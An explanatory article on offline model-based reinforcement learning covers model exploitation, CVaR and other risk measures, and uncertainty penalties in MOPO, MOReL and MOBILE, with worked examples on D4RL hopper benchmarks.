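# Risk-sensitive optimisation against model exploitation in offline reinforcement learning

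## Offline learning, model exploitation and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. Usually the program learns by trial and error in the environment where it will act. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns a decision rule only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. This suits fields such as healthcare and robotics, where random experiments are dangerous or expensive but records already exist.

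An offline learner can fit a model of the environment to recorded data and train inside that model. Every such model is wrong somewhere, and a learner that maximises predicted reward tends to find the places where the model predicts too much reward. Risk-averse optimisation, one proposed remedy, judges an action by the worse outcomes that several learned models predict. An action therefore scores poorly when the models disagree about it because they have little data on it.

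### The offline setting

The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

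The running example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its state consists of 11 numbers for the positions and speeds of its body and joints, and an action consists of three joint torques. The reward grows with forward speed. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a distribution over actions. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The two sides of an episode, the next reward and everything after it, fit together in the Bellman equation:

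Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (expected value of Q(s′,a′)),

where s′ comes from the transition function and a′ from the policy. Learning algorithms turn this equation into an update: they move their estimate on the left towards the right-hand side, which itself contains an estimate. This is bootstrapping, and it lets an error at one state spread to the states that lead there.

The offline learner has only a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where r is the reward received. The policy or mixture of policies that collected them is called the behaviour policy, and it is not assumed to be good. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that this separates offline reinforcement learning from imitation learning, which copies an expert. The offline learner instead uses the recorded rewards to identify which parts of the behaviour were worth keeping.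 But if the data never include the valuable regions of the state space, no algorithm can recover a policy that reaches them.

The central difficulty is distributional shift, the gap between the states and actions that the new policy visits and those in the dataset. For example, if the dataset shows a robot only hopping slowly, a new policy for running will soon put the robot into postures for which there is no data.

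### Learning inside a learned model

Most model-based algorithms in this field build on model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced for online learning. The offline version runs as follows.

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models. Each model is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for every component of the next state and for the reward. Training is by maximum likelihood: it minimises the average of −log T̂(s′|s,a) over the dataset, where T̂ is the network's predicted distribution. For a Gaussian this amounts to squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus a term that discourages large variances. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data, so the networks agree where data are plentiful and are free to differ elsewhere.

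2. Generate short rollouts. Draw a state at random from the dataset, let the current policy choose an action, pick one network at random, and sample the next state and reward from its Gaussian. Repeat for k steps and store the results. Successive steps of one rollout can come from different networks.

3. Train an actor-critic on a mixture of real and generated transitions. The critic is a network that estimates Q by bootstrapping, and the actor is the policy, which shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. The usual choice is soft actor-critic, which also gives the actor a bonus for keeping some randomness. Each training batch contains a fraction f of real transitions and 1 − f of generated ones; *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this fraction the real ratio.

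4. Return to the second step with the changed policy.

Rollouts are kept short because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. On the hopper, Janner and colleagues got their best results by lengthening rollouts from 1 to 15 steps over the course of training. Their models were still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but policies trained on rollouts of that length did worse, and 500-step rollouts were useless. Short rollouts can work in a 1,000-step task because they branch from stored states and the critic estimates the return after each rollout stops, though this introduces a different kind of error.

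### Why maximising finds the errors

Suppose a learner must choose one of five actions for the hopper in a given posture, and its estimates of the five returns have random errors that are large where the data are sparse. In this invented example the errors sum to zero, so the estimates are right on average.

| Action | Times in the data | True return | Error | Estimate | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
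| A | 400 | 60 | +1 | 61 | 2 |
| B | 350 | 55 | −2 | 53 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 50 | +6 | 56 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 40 | −25 | 15 | 20 |
| E | 2 | 45 | +20 | 65 | 20 |

E has the highest estimate, 65, so the learner chooses it and gets 45, when A would have given 60. The error on D is even larger but does no harm, because it is an underestimate and the learner doesn't choose D. Maximisation therefore favours actions whose values are overestimated. The effect grows with the number of options. If all actions are equally good and the errors are unbiased and normally distributed with standard deviation 10, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 12 on average with five actions and about 25 with a hundred.

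Model exploitation occurs when a policy chooses actions because a learned model wrongly predicts high reward for them. The hopper's actions are continuous, and the actor searches them with gradients over hundreds of thousands of updates, so it effectively chooses from an enormous number of options. The critic adds to the problem because the actor also learns to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates, and bootstrapping then spreads those overestimates.

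In online learning, the robot tries E, falls short of the model's prediction, and the new data correct the model. Janner and colleagues saw little exploitation. On the hopper, predicted returns tracked real returns closely, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. They attributed this to short rollouts, but their models also received fresh data from the current policy throughout training, which an offline model never does.

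The same paper bounds how far the two returns can part. The true return is at least the return under the model minus

2γ · r_max · (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · ε_π / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on the kind of data it was trained on, and ε_π is the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The formula is far too loose to use as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 1% and no change of policy at all, it allows a gap of 198 · r_max, while the largest return anyone could achieve is 100 · r_max. Its shape is still informative, because the permitted gap widens as the policy moves away from the data.

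An alternative, based on the last column of the table, is to subtract the typical error from each estimate. The scores become 59, 51, 51, −5 and 45, so the learner picks A. This approach, called pessimism, deliberately lowers estimates where the data give little support. It can also make the learner miss the best action. If E's true return had been 65, the learner would have passed over it and could not have discovered the mistake without new data. Pessimism also requires a value for the typical error, which the learner is not given.

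### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself, such as gusts of wind that push the hopper, and it remains however much data one collects.

An ensemble of Gaussian networks gives rough estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The variance within each network's prediction estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the networks' means estimates the epistemic part. If five networks all predict a forward speed of 2 metres per second for some action, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If they predict 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 for an action far from the data, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance is 0.51, of which 0.50 comes from disagreement. Because the two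 parts add, the spread of samples from the whole ensemble does not show how much of the variance came from each.

The split is only as reliable as the networks. Five networks trained on much the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, and Rigter notes that uncertainty estimates from neural networks are often unreliable.

Which kinds of uncertainty a learner should avoid depends on how it will be used. If the goal is the highest average return over many episodes, there is reason to avoid epistemic uncertainty, because it allows model exploitation, but not random disturbances such as gusts of wind, because their effects average out. If a robot will run only once, beside a staircase, there is reason to avoid both, because there are no other episodes to average out a fall.

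### Measures of risk

A risk measure ρ turns a distribution of outcomes into a single number, usually giving bad outcomes extra weight. In finance and operations research the outcomes are mostly costs, but here they are returns, so higher is better.

The simplest candidate is a variance penalty, which scores a policy by its mean return minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the degree of caution. It is easy to compute, but it has the serious flaw of penalising returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it. Suppose one policy always returns 10, and another returns 10 half the time and 30 otherwise. The second never returns less than the first, but its mean is 20 and its variance is 100, so with λ = 0.2 it scores 0, while the first scores 10.

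Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad tail. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Consider ten episodes of the hopper with these returns, in order:

20, 40, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 115.

The mean is 80. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the mean of the five lowest returns, which is 59. At α = 0.2 it is the mean of 20 and 40, which is 30, and at α = 0.1 it is 20. A smaller α is more cautious, and α = 1 gives back the ordinary mean. A plodding policy that returned 70 every time would lose to this one on the mean and beat it easily on CVaR at 0.2. (Some authors who work with costs number the levels the other way round, so that 0.95 means the worst 5%.)

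Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, give the equivalent formula that many algorithms use, for a random return Z:

CVaR = the maximum over y of y − (1/α) · (expected value of max(y − Z, 0)).

For the ten returns with α = 0.2, setting y = 40 gives 40 − 5 · (20/10) = 30, as before. This form is useful because a learner can estimate the expectation from samples and search for y by gradient steps, without sorting the returns.

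CVaR belongs to the class of coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions. For returns, Luo and Delage state them as follows:

- Monotonicity: if one return is never higher than another, its risk-adjusted value is not higher either.
- Translation invariance: a guaranteed bonus of c raises the value by exactly c.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the value.
- Concavity: a mixture of two returns is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values, so that diversifying never hurts.

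The variance penalty fails the first condition, as the example showed. Value at risk, the plain quantile that banks long used, fails the last, and it also ignores how bad the returns below the quantile are. If the 20 in the list is replaced by −500, value at risk at 0.2 is still the second-worst return, 40, while CVaR at 0.2 falls from 30 to −230. Each coherent measure also equals an ordinary expected return under a worst-case reweighting of the outcomes, which matters for algorithms.

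Robust optimisation is closely related to risk measures. It takes a set of plausible models, without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst one. CVaR approaches this worst case as α goes to zero. Rigter objects that the fully robust version can give up performance in nearly every plausible case to protect against a very unlikely one.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies CVaR to a learned ensemble in a small experiment with a single step, a one-dimensional action, and a reward equal to the next state. Ordinary value estimates from the ensemble peaked at an action of 1, outside the data, which is an example of model exploitation. CVaR at 0.1 over the same predictions gave that region lower values and was highest at an action of −0.35, inside the data. It also ranked −0.35 above 0.4, the action in the data with the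 best average outcome, because outcomes at 0.4 were noisy. CVaR therefore penalised both the model's uncertainty outside the data and the noise in outcomes, but a user who cared only about the average would have wanted only the first penalty.

### Risk over many steps

In a task with many steps there are two natural places to apply a risk measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total return of the episode. Dynamic risk applies it again at every step, to the value of the state that comes next:

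V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · ρ(V(s′)).

This is the Bellman equation with the expectation replaced by ρ.

Static and dynamic risk measures can recommend different actions. Suppose the hopper has an even chance of stumbling early on. If it does not stumble, it returns 100. If it does, it can recover carefully, for a certain return of 30, or boldly, for a return of 10 or 60 with equal probability. At the start, static CVaR with α = 0.5 is the average return over the worst half of all episodes, which are those with a stumble. This is 30 for the careful recovery and 35 for the bold one, so the best plan is to recover boldly. If CVaR is recalculated after a stumble, the careful recovery is still worth 30, but the bold one is worth only 10, the worse half of its outcomes. The hopper should now abandon its plan, even though the plan already allowed for a stumble.

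This is called time inconsistency, and static risk has it because the total return, and so the boundary of the bad tail, depends on the whole episode. To carry out the best static plan, the policy has to depend on what has happened so far in the episode. Luo and Delage point out that this is true of nearly every static risk measure except the mean and the two extremes. Dynamic risk avoids the problem by valuing the stumble at 30, assuming a careful recovery, and keeping that value. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and standard algorithms need little change.

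Dynamic risk lacks the clear meaning of static risk. Static CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean return of the worst 20% of episodes, which an engineer can explain to a customer. Dynamic CVaR applies the risk measure again at every step, so the caution compounds. With α = 0.5 and an independent coin-flip between a gain and a loss at each of ten steps, it equals the return of an episode in which all ten flips are losses, which happens about once in a thousand episodes. Rigter describes dynamic risk as potentially much more conservative than static risk at the same α, and harder to interpret.

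### Earlier work on uncertain parameters

Risk aversion about the model itself predates deep offline learning. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) starts from the observation that designers estimate the parameters of a decision process from data, so a strategy's real performance often differs a good deal from what they expected. Its percentile criterion selects the policy with the highest return that can be guaranteed at a given level of confidence, such as 90%, over the plausible parameters. This is value at risk with respect to epistemic uncertainty. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard and approximates it by robust optimisation.

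In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) applied CVaR over models to neural-network policies for a hopper. They had a simulator but did not know the robot's physical constants, so they put a probability distribution over them. Each round of training draws many settings of the constants, runs one trajectory under each, and improves the policy using only the worst 10% by return. The first rounds use every trajectory, because starting with the worst 10% made learning unstable. Policies trained on a single torso mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. The policy trained on the worst 10%, with masses drawn around a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, stayed upright over the whole range tested and lost almost no speed. Each trajectory keeps one set of constants throughout, so the risk is static. An MBPO-style ensemble, which can switch networks at every step,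 fits more naturally with dynamic risk.

The hopper result is encouraging, but the problem was easier than offline learning. Only a few constants of an otherwise correct simulator were uncertain, and the method also allowed collecting data from the real system to narrow the distribution. An offline learner has to get its whole distribution over models from one dataset.

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) gives the time-consistent version of the idea. At each stage, the method takes an ordinary expectation over the environment's randomness, then applies a risk measure over the posterior distribution of the unknown parameters given the data so far. The result is averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. The policy must carry the posterior as part of its state, which takes a lot of computation. The method was tested on a betting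 game and an inventory problem, both much smaller problems than controlling a hopping robot.

### The D4RL locomotion datasets

Researchers have tested nearly all the deep algorithms in this field on *D4RL*, a benchmark assembled by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). Its locomotion part uses three simulated robots: the hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah, a flat, two-legged running figure. Each robot comes with several datasets, which differ in the policies that collected them.

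- Random: one million steps from a policy with random initial weights.
- Medium: one million steps from a soft actor-critic agent whose online training was stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything that the medium agent experienced during its training, from the first flailing onwards.
- Medium-expert: two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

Scores follow the formula 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a soft actor-critic agent with full online training. Scores can exceed 100.

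The composition of the data affects how any result should be interpreted. The table combines dataset sizes from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) with the scores of the recorded trajectories from *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023). The scores in the last row are converted from raw returns in the first paper.

| Dataset | Transitions | Average score in the data | Best score in the data |
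|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 1,000,000 | 41 | 45 |
| hopper-medium | 1,000,000 | 44 | 100 |
| walker2d-medium | 1,000,000 | 62 | 92 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 202,000 | 27 | 42 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 402,000 | 17 | 99 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 302,000 | 15 | 90 |

A score of 90 on hopper-medium-replay is far above the dataset's average, but the dataset already contains episodes that good, so a learner could reach that score by finding and copying them. A score of 60 on halfcheetah-medium is better than any episode in the dataset, so the policy must have gone beyond the data to reach it. A learned model can help most in the second case, but the policy also has the most opportunity to exploit the model's errors there. The medium-replay datasets have grown since the first release, in which the hopper dataset held only about 201,000 transitions, so results from the earliest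 papers are not always based on the same data as later ones.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Minari* that D4RL remains the default benchmark but depends on simulator software that nobody maintains any longer. Their newer locomotion datasets use stronger experts, with returns 1.34 times as high as those of D4RL's experts on halfcheetah and 1.49 times as high on walker2d, so a score of 100 on these datasets represents a higher return than a score of 100 on D4RL.

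Two limits of D4RL matter for risk-averse methods. Fu and colleagues warned that researchers often tune their settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do, and the degree of caution is one of these settings. They also listed randomness in the environment among the things that the benchmark does not explore. Its locomotion tasks are deterministic, so high scores on them can show that a method copes with epistemic uncertainty but provide almost no evidence of how it handles aleatoric risk.

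## Subtracting model uncertainty from the reward (MOPO and MOReL)

A pessimistic method needs an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be. Two groups independently proposed taking this estimate from the ensemble and building it into the learned model, so that an ordinary learning algorithm could run inside the model unchanged. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, while *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) ends the episode there.

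### The lower bound

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, replaces the reward r(s,a) with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The rest of the algorithm is essentially MBPO. The justification is a proof that, if u and λ are large enough, a policy's return under the penalised model never exceeds its true return.

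The proof compares the two returns one step at a time. Imagine running a policy π in the learned model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on. With j = 0 the whole episode is real, and as j grows the episode takes place more and more in the model. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single real transition with a modelled one. The effect of that replacement depends on

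G(s,a) = (expected V(s′) under the model) − (expected V(s′) in the real environment),

where V is the policy's true value function. Adding up the replacements gives an exact identity: the return in the model minus the true return equals γ times the discounted sum of G over the steps that π takes in the model.

The learner does not know V, so it cannot compute G, but it can bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). The size of G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. (This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1.) Suppose that u is at least this distance everywhere, and set λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ). The penalty at each step then covers the most that the model could be overestimating, so

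true return ≥ return under the penalised model.

This penalty is severe if taken literally. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99 · r_max, so a distance of 0.01 cancels 99% of the largest possible reward. In a deterministic simulator such as the hopper's, the distance is 1 unless the prediction is exactly right. Yu and colleagues also give a version that uses the distance between the predicted and actual next states, which can be small. This version requires a limit on how steeply the true value changes between nearby states, which they concede generally can't be verified offline.

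The same argument gives a guarantee for the policy that MOPO finally learns. Write U(π) for the discounted sum of u over the steps that π takes in the model. The penalised return of π is below its true return by at most 2λU(π), because the penalty removes λU(π) and the model may underestimate by as much again. The learned policy has the highest penalised return, so its true return is at least

(true return of π) − 2λU(π), for every policy π.

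Suppose one policy has a true return of 80 and λU = 15, and another has a true return of 60 and λU = 3. Subtracting 2λU from each return gives 50 and 54, so MOPO is guaranteed a return of at least 54. It may not find the stronger policy, because the model is too uncertain along that policy's path. U should be small for the behaviour policy, which collected the data, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

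All of this fails if u does not bound the error. Where u is too small, the model can overestimate the return even after the penalty, and a learner that maximises penalised return will tend to find those places. A u that is too large everywhere keeps the bound valid but rules out good policies.

### What MOPO's penalty measures

MOPO's implementation computes u with a heuristic that combines each network's predicted standard deviations into one number and takes the largest of these numbers across the ensemble. Yu and colleagues say this heuristic has no theoretical guarantee.

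Yu and colleagues intended this statistic to capture both kinds of uncertainty. But a network's predicted spread estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) labels the statistic "max aleatoric". Taking the maximum adds some epistemic uncertainty, but only to the extent that the networks disagree about the noise. It ignores disagreement between their means, which is the usual sign of missing data. In the earlier example, the five networks predicted speeds from 1 to 3 metres per second for the unfamiliar action, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, so MOPO's u is 0.1. For the familiar action, all five agreed on the speed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so u is 0.5.

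This matters less on D4RL's locomotion tasks. They are deterministic, so a large predicted spread mostly means that the network fits badly, and the spread is a rough indicator of model error. In a noisy environment, a penalty based on the spread would also penalise harmless randomness.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 locomotion datasets from the first release of D4RL, choosing λ and the rollout length for each dataset by final performance. MOPO scored 36.7 on average, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which has no penalty, and 4.1 for soft actor-critic, which has no model. The penalty did not always help. On hopper-medium-expert, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0, while imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9.

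The penalty helped most on tasks that were not demonstrated in the data. In one, Yu and colleagues took data from a halfcheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to include points for height. The best episode in the data scored 1,809 under the new rewards, while MOPO averaged 4,017. Without the penalty, the average was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across six runs. Penalising disagreement between the models' mean predictions gave 3,577, and penalising the model's true error, which only a simulator can supply, gave 3,819. On the ordinary halfcheetah-medium-replay data, the average return was about 6,400 with or without the penalty, but the penalty made the runs much more consistent.

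This generalisation had limits. From recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, MOPO learned to make the robot run at 30 degrees to that direction, and it scored higher than the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees it scored 841, against 1,954 for the best recorded episode.

### A threshold in place of a penalty

MOReL divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most α. Transitions from known pairs follow the learned model. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state named HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

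Kidambi and colleagues prove bounds in both directions for rewards between −R_max and R_max, with κ = R_max. Leaving aside errors in the starting states, a policy's return in this pessimistic model exceeds its true return by at most 2γ · R_max · α/(1 − γ)². It can fall short of the true return by that amount plus

2 · R_max/(1 − γ) · (expected value of γ^T),

where T is the step at which the policy first meets an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.37 for T = 100 and 0.007 for T = 500, so a policy that strays late loses little. The proofs for both MOPO and MOReL take the reward function as known; *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version of MOReL's guarantee for a learned reward.

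In practice, MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted means, which captures only epistemic uncertainty. If this distance exceeds a user-tuned threshold, MOReL treats the state-action pair as unknown and ends the rollout with a large negative reward. Because this stops rollouts that reach unknown pairs, MOReL can let the others run for up to 400 steps on the hopper task, where MOPO's lasted 5.

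Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on their own hopper data. They report raw returns and express the threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

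The model underestimates the true return at thresholds up to 1.0, consistent with the theory. It overestimates the return when the threshold is looser or absent, which is a sign of model exploitation. The strictest threshold performs worst, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to abrupt terminations that make the policy harder to optimise.

The rollouts in this test stopped with no negative reward. That was enough because the hopper earns positive rewards for progress and forfeits them when the rollout stops. In a task where most rewards are negative, the policy would have an incentive to stop early. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in uncertain regions without a large negative reward.

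### Three actions, two rankings

An invented example shows how far the two methods can differ. Suppose the hopper can take three actions in some posture. Each gives an immediate reward of 2, and the steps after it are familiar, so neither method penalises them. Let γ = 0.9, λ = 5 and κ = 1, and let MOReL's threshold be 1.

| Action | Predicted return | Largest predicted standard deviation | Largest disagreement | MOPO score | MOReL score |
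|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, steady | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 19 | 20 |
| B: familiar, noisy | 24 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 14 | 24 |
| C: rarely tried | 26 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 24 | −7 |

MOPO subtracts five times the predicted standard deviation and ranks the actions C, A, B from best to worst. MOReL does not penalise A or B but sends C to HALT, which gives C a total of 2 − 0.9 · 1/(1 − 0.9) = −7 and reverses the ranking to B, A, C. If the networks are overestimating C, MOPO has chosen it because of a model error. MOPO has also given up average return to avoid the noise in B if that noise is real.

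Most of this difference comes from the choice of statistic. If MOPO used disagreement as its u, the scores would be 19.5, 22.5 and 18.5, in the same order as MOReL's. The threshold still matters. If the predicted return of C were 31 instead of 26, its penalised score would be 23.5, the highest of the three, but MOReL would still reject it. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer rule, which lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The drawback is that a large enough overestimate outweighs any finite penalty.

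### How well the penalties track real errors

The example is designed to make the two statistics differ. Lu and colleagues tested both on D4RL data in two ways. First, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on others for the same robot. Then, to examine model exploitation directly, they trained policies inside the models with no penalty, kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed each of their steps in the simulator to find the true next state.

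The table gives rank correlations between each statistic and the model's true error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, so it includes both the predicted noise and the disagreement between means.

| Statistic | Halfcheetah, other datasets | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
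|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The three statistics perform similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. On the halfcheetah, all three do noticeably worse on policies that exploit the model, where a penalty is most needed. Two other published statistics, which compare the networks' full probability distributions, have almost no correlation with error on the halfcheetah.

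Lu and colleagues also found that errors within a rollout come in spikes, so a rollout can pass through a bad prediction and return to states where the model is accurate. The three statistics in the table are good at ranking spikes above ordinary steps, but much worse at isolating the largest spikes. For the largest 1% of errors, average precision (roughly, the share of flagged steps that really are among those errors, averaged over thresholds) was between 0.20 and 0.26. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance, but most flagged steps are still false alarms.

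Uncertainty also tracked the model's error more closely than it tracked distance from the data. Models were sometimes accurate far from any recorded transition and sometimes wrong close to one. An uncertainty penalty therefore does more than keep the policy near the dataset.

### How much the settings matter

Lu and colleagues then reran MOPO with different settings on the 12 datasets from the first D4RL release.

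| Version of MOPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original penalty and settings | 34.2 |
| One new setting for every dataset | 49.0 |
| Better of two new settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| Separate search for each dataset | 65.2 |

The single new setting used the ensemble standard deviation from ten networks, 20-step rollouts and an automatic rule for λ. The separate searches produced settings with 6 to 13 networks, rollouts of 5 to 47 steps and λ between 0.2 and 39. The score on hopper-medium-expert rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with MOPO's own statistic, but this used 12 networks, 43-step rollouts and λ = 39. The search did not improve the score on halfcheetah-medium.

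These experiments changed several settings at once, so they do not show how much each contributes. Separate measurements showed that no ensemble size was best everywhere. Statistics that take a maximum over the ensemble change as networks are added, so a λ tuned for seven networks may be wrong for twelve. The choice between the ensemble's standard deviation and its variance also mattered, even though both rank actions the same way. Using the variance never gave good scores on the hopper, but it did better than the standard deviation on the halfcheetah.

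MOReL's published average on D4RL was 64.4, ahead of MOPO's, but tuning alone closed the gap, so the threshold may not explain MOReL's lead. Lu and colleagues add that MOReL's figure comes from a later release of the data with better hopper episodes, and that its code differs from the paper. For instance, the code has no HALT state and sets a minimum rollout length that is not in the paper. They could not tell whether MOReL did well because of its pessimistic model or despite it.

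All these scores are from 2020 and 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. The tuned scores also depended on about 200 hours of GPU time per dataset and the kind of simulator testing that Fu and colleagues had warned about. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and MOReL's pessimistic model as interchangeable parts that a designer can combine in one algorithm.

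### What the data must cover

MOPO's guarantee illustrates a general result, that pessimism reduces how much the data must cover. A learner that simply maximises return in the model can fall short of a good policy π* by λU(π*) + λU(π̂), because the model may underestimate π* by λU(π*) and overestimate the chosen policy π̂ by λU(π̂). The learner picks π̂ using a model that already contains these errors, so keeping the second term small requires data that cover every policy it might pick. With pessimism, the shortfall is at most 2λU(π*), so the data need to cover only the good policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call these requirements all-policy and single-policy coverage.

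Theorists usually measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. In its simplest form, this is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a good policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If a good policy spends 10% of its time on pairs that make up 0.1% of the dataset, the coefficient is at least 100. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results in which the number of samples needed grows polynomially with this coefficient. If the good policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds, unless further assumptions let the learner generalise.

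The dataset only has to cover individual states and actions, which is an advantage over methods that reweight whole recorded episodes. Jiang and Xie show that such methods can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer. If the new policy is at most 1.1 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any action, the weight on a 100-step episode can still reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

The theory is most complete for problems with a small number of states and actions. In these problems, the learner can count how often each state-action pair occurs and subtract a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so a pair with 4 records gets ten times the penalty of a pair with 400. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based algorithms reach the best possible statistical performance in this setting. The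 hopper's states are continuous and almost never repeat, so an ensemble statistic replaces the count. The guarantee then holds only if that statistic bounds the error.

Even a perfect penalty cannot make up for missing data. Kidambi and colleagues prove this with a chain of states where only the last gives a reward. Each state has three actions, one of which moves the agent forward, and the dataset shows which one only at the two ends of the chain. An agent that starts at the beginning has to guess the actions in between, and its expected time to reach the reward grows exponentially with the length of the chain. No offline algorithm can avoid this, because the dataset would be the same whichever actions were right.

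## Penalising uncertainty about long-term value (MOBILE, CBOP and QU-SAC)

MOPO's bound multiplies the model's error about the next state by the largest possible value, as if every such error could eliminate a whole episode's reward. Most errors reduce the reward by far less, though a few do reduce it by about that much.

In an example with invented numbers, five models predict what follows two of the hopper's actions, and the hopper falls if its torso leans more than 0.2 radians.

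| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| What the models disagree about | Speed of the foot joint | Angle of the torso |
| Their predictions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.180, 0.190, 0.195, 0.205, 0.210 |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 1.41 | 0.011 |
| Values of the predicted states | 59, 60, 60, 60, 61 | 60, 60, 60, 0, 0 |
| Standard deviation of the values | 0.63 | 29.4 |

A penalty on state disagreement is about 130 times larger for A than for B, although the models all give A a value of about 60. Two of the five models predict that B ends in a fall, yet B receives almost no penalty. Rescaling the coordinates would narrow the gap but not fix the problem, because a difference of 0.01 radians matters a great deal near the tipping point and hardly at all when the hopper is upright.

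### MOBILE: disagreement between Bellman targets

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed comparing the models' predictions only after the critic has turned them into values. In their algorithm, MOBILE, network i gives its own version of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation,

y_i(s,a) = r + γ · (average of Q(s′,a′)),

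with s′ drawn from network i and a′ from the policy. The critic's target for a generated transition is then

r + γ · Q(s′,a′) − β · (standard deviation of y_1, …, y_N),

where β sets the degree of caution. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.6 for A and 29 for B.

1. Fit the ensemble and generate short rollouts, as in MBPO.
2. For each generated state and action in a training batch, sample ten next states from every network and average the critic's values network by network.
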